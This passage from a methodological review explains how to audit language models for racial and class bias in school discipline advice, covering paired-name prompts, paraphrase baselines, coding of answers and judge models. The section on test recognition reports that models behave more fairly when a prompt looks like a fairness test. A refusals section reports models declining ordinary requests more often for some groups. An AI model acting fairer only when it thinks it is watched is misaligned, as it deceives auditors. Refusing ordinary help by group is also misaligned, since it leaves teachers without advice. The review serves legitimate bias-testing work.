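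In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) applied this design to GPT-4 and five other models. They wrote 42 prompts asking for advice that involved a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle. They gave GPT-4 each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 answers. Names associated with white men tended to get the most favourable answers, and names associated with black women the least favourable. The other models showed similar patterns. All six are long out of date, so we can't assume that current models have the same gaps.

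They found that most of the gaps disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, saw an extreme version of this in a pilot study that asked four models to rate patients' pain. When the case included the patient's own rating, two of the models copied it every time, so their ratings could not differ between groups. A referral that ends with "I am requesting a three-day suspension" could have the same effect, so auditors should test it with and without that sentence.

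The basic estimate is a mean difference between matched prompts. For each incident, the auditor averages the model's answers over several names and repeated runs, separately for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. With *N* incidents,

gap = [(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (A_N − B_N)] ÷ N

where A₁ is the average outcome for the first incident with group A's names and B₁ is the average for the same incident with group B's. If the outcome is 1 for suspension and 0 for anything milder, the gap is a difference in suspension rates. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the *N* differences divided by √N. For example, if the differences across 100 incidents average 3 percentage points and have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 1.5 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

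The subtraction works only if both groups' names appear with the same incidents. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe getting this wrong while checking whether reworded instructions changed models' ratings of job applications. Under one rewording, black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But the schedule for that check had accidentally paired black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

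### Answers that change with any rewording

Replacing "Greg" with "Darnell" changes the text as well as the student's apparent race, and almost any change to the text can alter a model's answer when the decision is close. Auditors therefore need a paraphrase baseline, which is how much a model's answers change when someone rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave two models 919 multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis, leaving out any in which the patient's gender was relevant. Swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 14.9 percent of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, though the first rate would look like serious bias without the second for comparison. The larger model's answers changed less often, 7.4 percent of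 the time with the gender swap and 6.0 percent with the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the identity cue does. When Yang and colleagues increased the proportion of text a paraphrase changed from 5 to 60 percent, the share of answers that flipped on one question about patient care rose from 6 to 14 percent. A baseline paraphrase that changed half of a referral would make almost any name effect look small. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues measured how much text each identity change altered and had another model write a paraphrase that altered a similar amount. In one case the gender swap changed a single word, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

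For each prompt, they then calculated how far the identity change moved the model's answer probabilities, subtracted how far the paraphrase moved them, and tested whether the average excess was above zero. Their preferred distance measures include the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a simpler example using percentages, suppose a model recommends suspension 40 percent of the time for a referral about Greg, 52 percent for the same referral about Darnell, and 50 percent for a reworded referral about Greg. The name moved the rate by 12 points and the paraphrase by 10, so the excess is 2 points.

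Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine a set of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of change, three questions about treatment, two models and five measures. Only 5 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, on the smaller model, and none involved gender. The method can detect a strong effect, since swapping the gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" 87 percent of the time for one model and 96 percent for the other.

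Most of these tests measure how much the answers change, but in discipline the direction matters more. Suppose changing the name flips a model's recommendation for 16 of 100 referrals. If 8 flips are towards suspension and 8 away from it, the two names have equal suspension rates. If all 16 are towards suspension for Darnell, his suspension rate is 16 points higher. A paraphrase that flips 16 referrals, half in each direction, would have the same flip rate as the name change in both cases, although the model is biased only in the second.

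Yang and colleagues show that a consistent shift in a model's preferences can have little effect on how often its answers flip. They asked models whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from male to female flipped the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but it consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50 percent to about 38 percent.

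Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios in which earlier researchers had found that a model's answers varied with race, gender and age. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, but none of the effects exceeded the paraphrase baseline. However, these tests measured only how much the answers changed, so we don't think they rule out a consistent shift in one direction. Yang and colleagues also caution that failing to exceed the baseline doesn't prove there is no effect. An auditor of discipline advice should also report the average direction in which the paraphrases move the advice. If the names shift the suspension rate by 5 points across many incidents and the paraphrases don't shift it, the names have an effect, even if individual answers vary just as much in both cases.

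Paraphrasing is riskier in a referral than in most texts. Replacing "didn't hand over his phone" with "refused to hand over his phone" adds an accusation. People who know school discipline should check the paraphrases, because any that change the meaning make the baseline too large, and the test can then miss real bias.

Another name from the same group provides a closer baseline for a name swap. In Young and Matthews's study, the model Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men when names were the only cue. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white male names. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the difference could have been mistaken for a racial one.

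Rerunning the unchanged prompt is also a useful check, but a weaker one than paraphrasing it. In the medical cases, Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of change, question and model. The change had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt in 14 of them, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

### Names, labels and dialect

An auditor can signal that a student is black with a name, an explicit label or a quotation in dialect. If a model responds to race itself, audits using these different cues should reach similar conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts conveyed the user's race and gender through a first name, a label,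 or earlier conversations between a model and someone from the same demographic group. Some prompts were also translated into African American Vernacular English to signal race. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

The researchers measured how each cue shifted the answer to every prompt, compared with no cue, and then correlated the shifts between cues. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of black names and 0.84 between names and labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. The shifts correlated at 0.98 between black and white users for the same cue, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race.

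The choice of cue could also reverse the conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues examined, the results favoured black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. An audit with a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of bias about a third of the time for race and just under a quarter of the time for gender.

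Models often fail to infer race from weaker cues such as names and dialect. In a test by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 correctly identified black users 99 percent of the time when the prompt contained a racial label, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time from names, depending on the list, and about 10 percent from dialect. These rates are far below the 90 percent or more that Gaebler's team found in its hiring audit, perhaps partly because Tonneau and colleagues gave only first names and allowed "unknown" as an answer. Auditors who rely on names should therefore check whether the models they test can infer race from them.

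A cue can change the advice even when the model doesn't infer the student's race from it. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user who wrote in dialect was black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. Dialect also alters grammar, vocabulary and formality, and the model may have responded to those. In a discipline prompt, dialect would usually appear only in a short quotation from the student, so its effect could be much smaller than when the whole request is in dialect.

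Names signal class as well as race. When Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much to offer for a house, some answers included the assumption that a white seller's neighbourhood had higher prices than a black seller's. If a model recommends suspending DeShawn more often than Jake, the difference might likewise reflect an assumption that DeShawn's family is poorer.

To investigate this, the auditor can add the same fact about family circumstances to both versions. Suppose the gap between DeShawn and Jake is 6 percentage points without that information and 2 points when the prompt says the student's parents are a dentist and an accountant. This would suggest that assumptions about class account for much of the gap. The 6-point gap would still matter, because teachers rarely mention what a student's parents do. The auditor could also ask people in advance what race and class they associate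 with each name, then choose black and white names that seem similar in class.

We think an audit of discipline advice should test at least names and explicit racial labels, and also dialect when the referral quotes the student. It should report the results for each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average could show no gap when a model is lenient towards students labelled black and harsh towards students with black names.

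### When a model recognises the test

One way to test for fairness is to show a model the same incident under four names, one from each racial group, in a single prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four profiles that were identical except for the names and asked for a ranking. The profiles described job applicants, credit applicants or emergency patients. The models tied all four every time, and did the same when the people described belonged to the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the profiles were otherwise identical, so the ties don't show how a model would treat two students whom teachers ask about separately.

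To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran put applications of different quality in each prompt and rotated the names across prompts. A version for discipline might look like this:

| Prompt | Late to class | Swore at a teacher | Broke a window | Started a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
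| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

Across the four prompts, each group appears once with each incident, so the auditor can compare the groups' average ranks. The auditor can't detect bias from a single prompt, because each student in it did something different. The auditor also has to rotate the order of the incidents so that each group appears equally often in each place on the list.

In separate sessions, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what they were for. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they labeled 100 percent of the transparent sets as fairness tests, along with 70 percent of the disguised sets and 74 percent of the placebo sets, in which all the names came from one group. When they answered in their own words, they described 89 percent of the transparent sets that way, but only 2 percent of the disguised sets, 5 percent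 of the placebo sets and none of the single applications. The list had apparently suggested the answer. Auditors should therefore ask the question without options, and submit one incident at a time unless they want to study comparisons between students.

It is harder to establish whether recognition changes a model's decisions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models moral dilemmas, using versions that stated a person's race and gender and versions that made the model deduce them from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, the models' tendency to switch to the option that was worse for the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while their tendency to switch to the better option rose by 0.9. The shift remained when the analysis included only puzzles the model had solved correctly. Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", meaning that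 a model is fairer when the prompt looks like a fairness test.

That interpretation is plausible, but average outcomes also worsened for men and white people, so the shift is not clearly discrimination against any particular group. Solving a hard puzzle first could also affect how a model handles the dilemma. The result mainly gives auditors of discipline advice a reason not to rely on explicit labels alone.

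### Answer format and order

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question could reverse an audit's conclusion. Martin Lukk had reported this for charitable aid, where models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in each format for hiring, lending and medical triage. If there were no real differences, about two of the 36 tests would fall below the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 was significant after this correction, and the reversal did not appear.

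Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that list position mattered more than demography. Neither rewording the instructions nor having the model submit its answer through a software tool made a detectable difference. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results, which show that the way a test is set up can have as large an effect as the one it is meant to measure.

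The order in which students are named could matter when a school administrator pastes in a report on a fight and asks what to do about both students. Staff may tend to start with the student they blame. If they blame black students more often, a model that is harsher on whoever is named first will recommend heavier punishments for black students, even if it doesn't respond to race. An auditor who always put the black student first in paired prompts would mistake this for a response to race. Alternating the order would separate the two effects. To estimate what happens in practice, the auditor would also need to know which order staff use.

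### Showing that a null result means something

An audit that finds no gap may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting disparities, which means adding artificial differences of known size and testing whether the analysis recovers them. They did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
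| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis can't distinguish the two smallest disparities from zero.

An auditor of discipline advice could take the model's recorded answers, change "call home" to "suspend" in 5 percent of all the black students' cases, and check whether the estimated gap grows by about 5 points. This tests only the statistical analysis. It doesn't show that the model detected the students' race, which the auditor has to check with a separate question, or that the chosen incidents could reveal bias. If every incident involves a knife, for example, the model may recommend suspension for everyone.

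Equivalence tests check whether any remaining gap is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap she would consider negligible. She then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. Passing both at the 5 percent level is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely within the margins.

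Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the estimated gap is 1 point. With a standard error of 1 point, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6, so the auditor can rule out a gap as large as the margin. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that the gap is small.

Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities from the charitable aid study as equivalence margins. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty for black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is within their margin of 0.067, but they had to collect more data after seeing their first results. For lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty the size of the margin. The ratings passed the equivalence test, though only narrowly for hiring, where they favoured black applicants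 by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. That gap was not statistically significant after correction, but a model can pass an equivalence test and still have a small bias.

Precision can also differ between outcomes in the same audit. Across 24 model configurations, Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on their 10-point scale, and nearly all the differences on one large set of cases were within a quarter of a point. But their first study, which used only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. A discipline audit could easily produce precise severity ratings but very imprecise suspension rates.

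The choice of margin depends on the consequences. If a district sends a model 1,000 referrals for black students, a gap of 3 percentage points means 30 extra recommendations for suspension. Some districts may consider that unacceptable and would need a narrower margin and a larger test.

### Whether anyone can vary race alone

Some scholars object to the idea that an experiment can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, starts from the view that racial categories are products of slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices rather than natural traits. If so, race affects what a person's other characteristics mean, and changing the racial cue in a case changes more than one detail. An experiment that assumes otherwise reduces race to its outward signs. She also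 argues that "discrimination" is a moral judgement as well as a description, so a causal test can't detect it without an account of what race is and what makes the treatment wrong.

For example, a teacher writes in a referral that a boy "stared at me and put his hood up". A reader may find this more threatening if the boy is black, because people have long treated black boys as dangerous. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, it is misleading to say that the two versions of the referral describe the same conduct, with race added as a separate fact.

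Maya Sen and Omar Wasow take a less drastic position. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", with components such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and propose that researchers study the effects of the components they can vary. This fits the evidence that different cues affect models differently.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers another defense of audits. He argues that a résumé experiment changes a signal of race, not race itself, and that the result is informative because employers treat an applicant's name as a sign of race. This makes sense even if race is socially constructed. But inferring racial discrimination from a name effect requires a good argument that the names differ only in what they convey about race. Names also signal class, which is a practical reason to doubt that this condition always holds.

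We think the reply is enough to justify the test, as long as auditors describe the result as a response to a particular cue. If a model recommends suspending Darnell more often than Greg for the same referral, a school has reason to stop relying on its advice, whether the cause is race, assumed poverty or a more threatening reading of the word "hood". Kohler-Hausmann's argument is stronger when auditors go on to call a difference discrimination, or to treat the lack of a difference as fairness, because they can't tell from the size of a difference whether it is justified.

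Researchers also disagree about whether name tests show disparate treatment or disparate impact. Salinas and colleagues say that audits like theirs measure the effect of names, not race, and so are better evidence of disparate impact, although they note that some legal scholars disagree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also question the common assumption that an effect of perceived race amounts to disparate treatment. A federal Title VI complaint now has to allege disparate treatment, so one based on a name test would have to argue that the name stood in for race. Results from explicit racial labels would strengthen that argument.

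### Compared with the problems of school records

Paired prompts remove two problems with studies of school records, selective reporting and unrecorded differences in conduct, because every incident appears with every group's names. But it is less clear what differs between the groups than it is in school records. A principal in Louisiana or North Carolina was responding to a real student and to everything the principal associated with that student's race. The resulting gap might include responses to class or to how parents complain, but those associations existed in the school. In a prompt, the auditor chooses the associations by picking a name or a label, and another auditor's choice could give the opposite result.

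The two methods therefore need different additional evidence. Researchers who use school records need better information about what students did. Auditors can submit another million prompts with the same 20 names and get a very precise estimate, but it will still apply only to those names. They would learn more from adding a second kind of cue or a description of the student's family. Auditors can easily make these additions, whereas a researcher can't ask a principal to decide last year's case again with one detail changed.

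## Turning written advice into outcomes that can be compared

School records list sanctions, such as a two-day suspension, that researchers can count directly. A language model usually returns several paragraphs that mix sanctions, support and suggestions for next time. Auditors have to turn those paragraphs into outcomes they can compare, and their choice of outcome can determine whether an audit finds a gap and which student the advice seems to favour.

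### Asking for a single choice

The simplest approach is to have the model choose from a list of possible responses ordered by severity. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to assign each of a set of invented emergency calls one of five priority levels, adapted from a system that real dispatchers use. Each level corresponds to a police response, so nobody has to judge how urgent a written answer sounds. A district's code of conduct could supply a similar scale for discipline: no action, a warning, a call home, detention, suspension and expulsion.

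The scale has to cover the sanctions that matter. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a discipline scale that stops at a formal warning, so it can't detect a difference in suspensions. The incidents also have to be ambiguous enough for responses to differ. Guey and colleagues found that identity cues changed the average priority by only 0.015 levels for calls describing violence in progress, compared with 0.207 levels for more ambiguous calls.

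Averages on such a scale can mislead because the steps aren't equal. Moving from no action to a warning has very little effect on a student, but it adds one point, the same as moving from detention to suspension, which makes the student miss a day of lessons. The auditor should also report how often the model chose each level.

A forced choice also rules out some good answers, such as "find out what happened first". The option a model picks may differ from what it would write to a principal who asked an open question. We think forced choices work best as a quick first test, with full written answers as the main evidence.

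### Coding the actions in a full answer

To score a written answer, coders record each action it recommends. Suppose an assistant principal describes a seventh-grader who ignored two requests to put his phone away, insulted the teacher and walked out. The model replies:

> Talk to Marcus privately today and ask what was going on before he left. Call home this afternoon so his family hears about it from you. A lunch detention would be a reasonable consequence. Once things have calmed down, set up a restorative meeting with his teacher. You might also offer a check-in with the counsellor. If he walks out again, consider a one-day in-school suspension.

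A restorative meeting brings together the people involved in an incident to discuss the harm and agree how to repair it. A coder might record the answer like this:

| Action | Recommended? | Order | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the student's account | Yes | 1 | Today |
| Contact parents | Yes | 2 | Today |
| Detention | Yes | 3 | None given |
| Restorative meeting | Yes | 4 | After things calm down |
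| Counselling | Optional | 5 | None given |
| Removal from class or school | Only if he does it again | 6 | None given |

The heaviest immediate sanction is detention. The suspension is conditional, so it needs its own code. If one coder counts it as a removal and another ignores it, they will disagree about the most important outcome in the audit. Conditional threats may also differ between groups, and an auditor who counts only immediate sanctions would miss that difference.

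Two answers can recommend the same actions in a different order and lead to different treatment. If an answer lists detention before a conversation with the student, the assistant principal may decide on the punishment before hearing the student's side. A simple measure of order is the share of answers that recommend hearing the student before any sanction.

### Comparing words across many answers

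Coders find only what their categories cover. To look for other differences, an auditor can collect all the answers about each group and test which words appear more often in one set. For a word that appears *a* times in group A's answers and *b* times in group B's, a basic version of the test is

z = [ln(odds of the word in A) − ln(odds of the word in B)] ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

where the odds are the word's count divided by the count of all other words. If "defiant" appears 120 times in 50,000 words about one group and 60 times in 50,000 words about the other, z is about 4.4, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. Researchers often add an adjustment that stops rare words from producing extreme scores.

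This test flags words for a person to check. If it covers 1,000 words, about 50 will pass the threshold by chance. It also doesn't distinguish "suspend him" from "avoid suspending him", and it counts five uses of a word in one answer as if they came from five answers.

### When kinder wording is worse treatment

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used a word-level comparison to study feedback on student writing. They took 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama) to comment on each essay as a middle school English teacher would. Some prompts said nothing about the student, while others added a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation."

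The models gave different feedback on identical essays depending on how the student was labelled. They used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often for students labelled black than for students labelled white, and "evidence", "claim", "unclear" and "specific" less often. Students labelled Hispanic got more comments about formal English and family. For students labelled as having a learning disability, the models suggested shorter, simpler sentences and wrote less about reasoning and analysis. They used "love" more often for girls and commented more on evidence and detail for boys.

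A student who is told that her essay is powerful, but not that its second claim lacks evidence, has less to work with when she revises it. Yet if the feedback were scored for positive tone, the models would probably appear to favour black students over white ones. Researchers have found that some teachers also hold back criticism of minority students' work, for fear of seeming racist.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of the text changed. When they labelled a student black, that group's list of 20 distinctive words rose from about 1.0 to 2.9 percent of the words in the feedback. They chose the list from the same feedback, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. The study didn't test whether students wrote worse essays after getting the feedback, and Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing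 When It Knows Their Race* that the study left out the newest models. We therefore treat the study as a clear example of how tone can mislead an auditor, but as weaker evidence about current products.

The same discipline advice can help or harm a student, depending on how it is carried out. Suppose a model suggests counselling for Darnell twice as often as for Greg after the same outburst. The counselling might help Darnell and replace a detention, or it might be added to the detention, take him out of maths every Tuesday, and rest on a guess that he has problems at home. Advice to "be mindful of his cultural background" could prompt a teacher to check for a misunderstanding, or could suggest that his culture explains why he swore at her.

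Coders can tell these apart by recording whether the extra suggestion replaces a sanction or adds to one, whether it responds to a fact in the referral, and whether anything useful is missing from the answer. For example, if the answers about Darnell mention culture and the answers about Greg recommend moving his seat away from a rival, Greg has received the more practical help.

### When the direction is unclear

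A more severe sanction is clearly worse for the student who receives it, but many other outcomes aren't clearly good or bad for the student. Adamczyk and colleagues asked how quickly a school should intervene, on a scale from "monitor only" to "immediate". A higher score could mean faster help or closer surveillance.

The direction can also depend on whose interests the auditor considers. In one of the calls that Guey and colleagues wrote, a caller says a man followed her home at night. Describing him as black lowered the call's priority by an average of 0.22 levels in English. A lower priority is more lenient towards the man but gives the caller less protection. A school faces the same conflict when one student bullies another, since mild advice about the bully may leave the victim unprotected.

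In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers to questions from an eating disorder forum by their likely effect on a vulnerable reader, whatever their tone. They gave no credit for a disclaimer attached to harmful advice. An audit of discipline advice can apply the same standard by recording a recommended suspension as a suspension, even if the answer begins "we want to support him."

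When people disagree about the likely effect of the advice, the auditor can remove the identity cues from pairs of answers, show them to parents and school staff, and ask which answer they would want for their own child. The auditor should decide what counts as better treatment before seeing the results. If there is no agreement on which direction is better for an outcome, the auditor should report a difference without calling it better or worse treatment.

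### Checking the coders

Coders who know that an answer is about a student named Darnell may read it differently, so the auditor should replace names, pronouns and group labels with neutral markers. Some answers will still reveal the student's group, for instance by mentioning heritage. After coding, the coders can guess each student's group, and the accuracy of their guesses shows how well the masking worked. Masking also removes some references to identity that the auditor wants to measure, so a separate coder can count these in the unmasked text.

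At least two people should code the same sample independently. Raw agreement can look impressive when an action is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 answers as recommending removal, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They chose the same answers only 5 times, and each marked 5 that the other didn't. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

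Two coders who each marked 10 percent at random would agree 82 percent of the time. With observed agreement of 90 percent, kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a severity scale, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Auditors with thousands of answers to code often use another language model as the coder, or "judge". Wang, Chu and colleagues used a Claude model and compared its ratings with a clinician's on 628 judgements. Agreement was fairly good (weighted kappa 0.77), but the model rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18 percent of cases and higher in 7 percent.

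The check covered only answers to questions without a user profile. In the main experiment, the judge also read profiles giving the user's race, gender and body mass index, and the models' answers scored 15 to 25 points safer for users with a low index. The judge needed the profiles because safe advice depends on the reader. But we can't tell from the clinician's ratings whether the judge was equally accurate for thin and heavy users, so part of the gap could come from the judge's scoring rather than the advice.

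If the judge is more accurate for one group than for another, the audit can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a model recommends removal in 20 percent of its answers about each of two groups. If the judge detects 95 percent of those recommendations for one group and 75 percent for the other, the measured rates will be 19 and 15 percent.

The auditor can test the judge by giving it the same answer several times and changing only the student's identity. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on six older models, which chose the better of two texts labeled with descriptions of their writers. Swapping "Black" and "White" had small, inconsistent effects, but swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed one model's choices between stories by 74 percentage points. Each test used only 100 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a racial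 bias of a few points, which would be enough to distort a discipline audit.

Reading the judge's explanations is a poor substitute for this test. The education labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 65 points, but only 1.5 percent of its explanations mentioned education. Hiding the cue from the judge is even safer than running the test, provided that the coding doesn't depend on the cue.

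### Counting refusals by group

As in the hiring audit, models may fail to answer more often for some groups. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models neutral questions about pictures of people. One small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused 65 percent of the questions about pictures of Asian people, while the other five models answered normally. For text, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refused harmful requests about Jews and Muslims more often than those about other religious groups. A model that refuses to advise on a student's behaviour leaves the teacher without help, unlike one that protects a group by refusing to insult it.

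Dropping refusals from the comparison can reverse or hide a result. Suppose a model gets 100 referrals for each of two groups. It answers all of group B's and recommends suspension in 40. It refuses 20 of group A's and recommends suspension in 20 of the other 80. Among the answered referrals, the suspension rate is 25 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. But if the model would have recommended suspension in all 20 refused cases, the rate without refusals would be 40 percent for both groups.

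The auditor should report each group's refusals and calculate the suspension gap under the most and least favourable assumptions about the missing answers. The auditor should also code "I can't help with that" separately from "I'd need to know more before suggesting a consequence", since the second may be good advice. Refusals made up less than half a percent of answers in the dispatch and eating disorder studies, so this check will often take little time.

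### When the advice should differ

Identical advice for two students can be an error when one of them has a disability, whereas the comparisons so far have treated a difference in advice as a sign of possible bias. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Authority of school personnel*, requires a school to consider a student's disability when it removes the student for more than 10 school days in a row. The same duty applies to shorter removals that add up to more than 10 days and form a pattern.

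Within 10 school days of deciding on such a removal, the district, the parents and relevant members of the team responsible for the student's education plan must review the case. They ask whether the disability caused the conduct or had a "direct and substantial relationship" to it, and whether the conduct resulted directly from the school's failure to follow the plan. If either answer is yes, the school must assess the causes of the behaviour, write or revise a behaviour plan, and normally return the student to the original placement. If both answers are no, the school may apply its usual sanction but must keep educating the student.

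An auditor can turn these rules into test cases with known answers:

| Case involving a student with a disability | What correct advice includes |
|---|---|
| One-day suspension for walking out, with no earlier removals | No review, and no heavier sanction than for other students |
| 15-day suspension for repeated outbursts | The review, and notice to the parents |
| Fourth three-day suspension this year for similar behaviour | A warning that the removals may form a pattern |
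| Bringing a weapon to school | The option of another setting for up to 45 school days, whatever the review finds |
| No diagnosis yet, but a parent has requested an evaluation | A warning that the same protections may apply |

The August 2026 federal letter on race and discipline did not change these duties, as DREDF points out.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that suit such cases. The first is how often a model makes a distinction when it should, and the second is how often the distinctions it makes are correct. Suppose the law requires a review in 100 test cases and not in another 100. A model that recommends a review in 80 of the cases that require one and 40 of those that don't scores 80 percent on the first measure and 67 percent (80 of 120) on the second. A model that recommends a review in every case scores 100 percent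 on the first measure but 50 percent on the second.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising legitimate differences. Models often did better when a prompt asked whether a difference was warranted before asking for a decision. The tests did not cover school discipline, but they suggest that a school product with a hidden instruction to ignore all student characteristics might pass every identity swap and still fail to mention a legally required review. Auditors should therefore test the product with its own instructions in place.

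An auditor should allow advice to differ between students only when the difference follows from a fact in the prompt and a reason that applies to anyone with that fact. For example, the model can recommend an interpreter for the call home if the prompt says the parent speaks little English, but not if it only gives a Hispanic surname. The auditor can check this by including the same fact in prompts about students from different groups. If Darnell and Greg both have ADHD and both face a 15-day suspension, the model should recommend a disability review equally often for each.

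## What tests of models on student behaviour have found

We know of only a handful of published tests of language models on student behaviour. In some, the model recommends a punishment, while in others it writes a behaviour plan or gives a counsellor's opinion. In most, the answers varied with the student's race or class. However, the differences didn't always disadvantage the same groups, and several tests are too small or too old for us to learn much about current products from them.

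### Recommended punishments

In *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* (Kush, 2025), a researcher at Duquesne University gave ChatGPT 3.5 ten short referrals like those principals receive, including a cafeteria fight, suspected drugs in a locker and a boy who cursed in class. Each referral had five versions, which described the student as white, black, Hispanic, Asian American or Native American. Four experienced educators rated the advice highly, with average scores between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5.

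Kush reports that ChatGPT's advice was most consistent for dangerous or possibly criminal conduct and varied more for defiance and disrespect. For frequent defiance, it mentioned cultural sensitivity for the students from all four minority groups, but suggested outside support only for the white student. For frequent disrespect, it recommended enforcing consequences only for the white and black students. It also recommended trying restorative measures before suspension for everyone except the white student.

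After the cafeteria fight, ChatGPT's first recommendation was "suspension" for the white student and "immediate suspension" for the other four. This contrast is the most directly about punishment, but it comes from a violent incident, so it doesn't fit the general pattern Kush describes. The next sentence of the advice was the same for all five students and gave a range from a few days to several weeks.

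The article's text and its summary table also disagree about several referrals:

| Referral | Differences according to the text | Differences according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Cursing in class | Only the Native American student's advice began with cultural sensitivity, and only his left out training for teachers | Minor differences in tone |
| Frequent disrespect | Consequences and restorative measures varied by group | None of note |
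| Drugs in a locker | None | The white student got slightly more leniency |
| Offensive T-shirt | Cultural context came up for black and Hispanic students, but not for Asian American or Native American ones | None |

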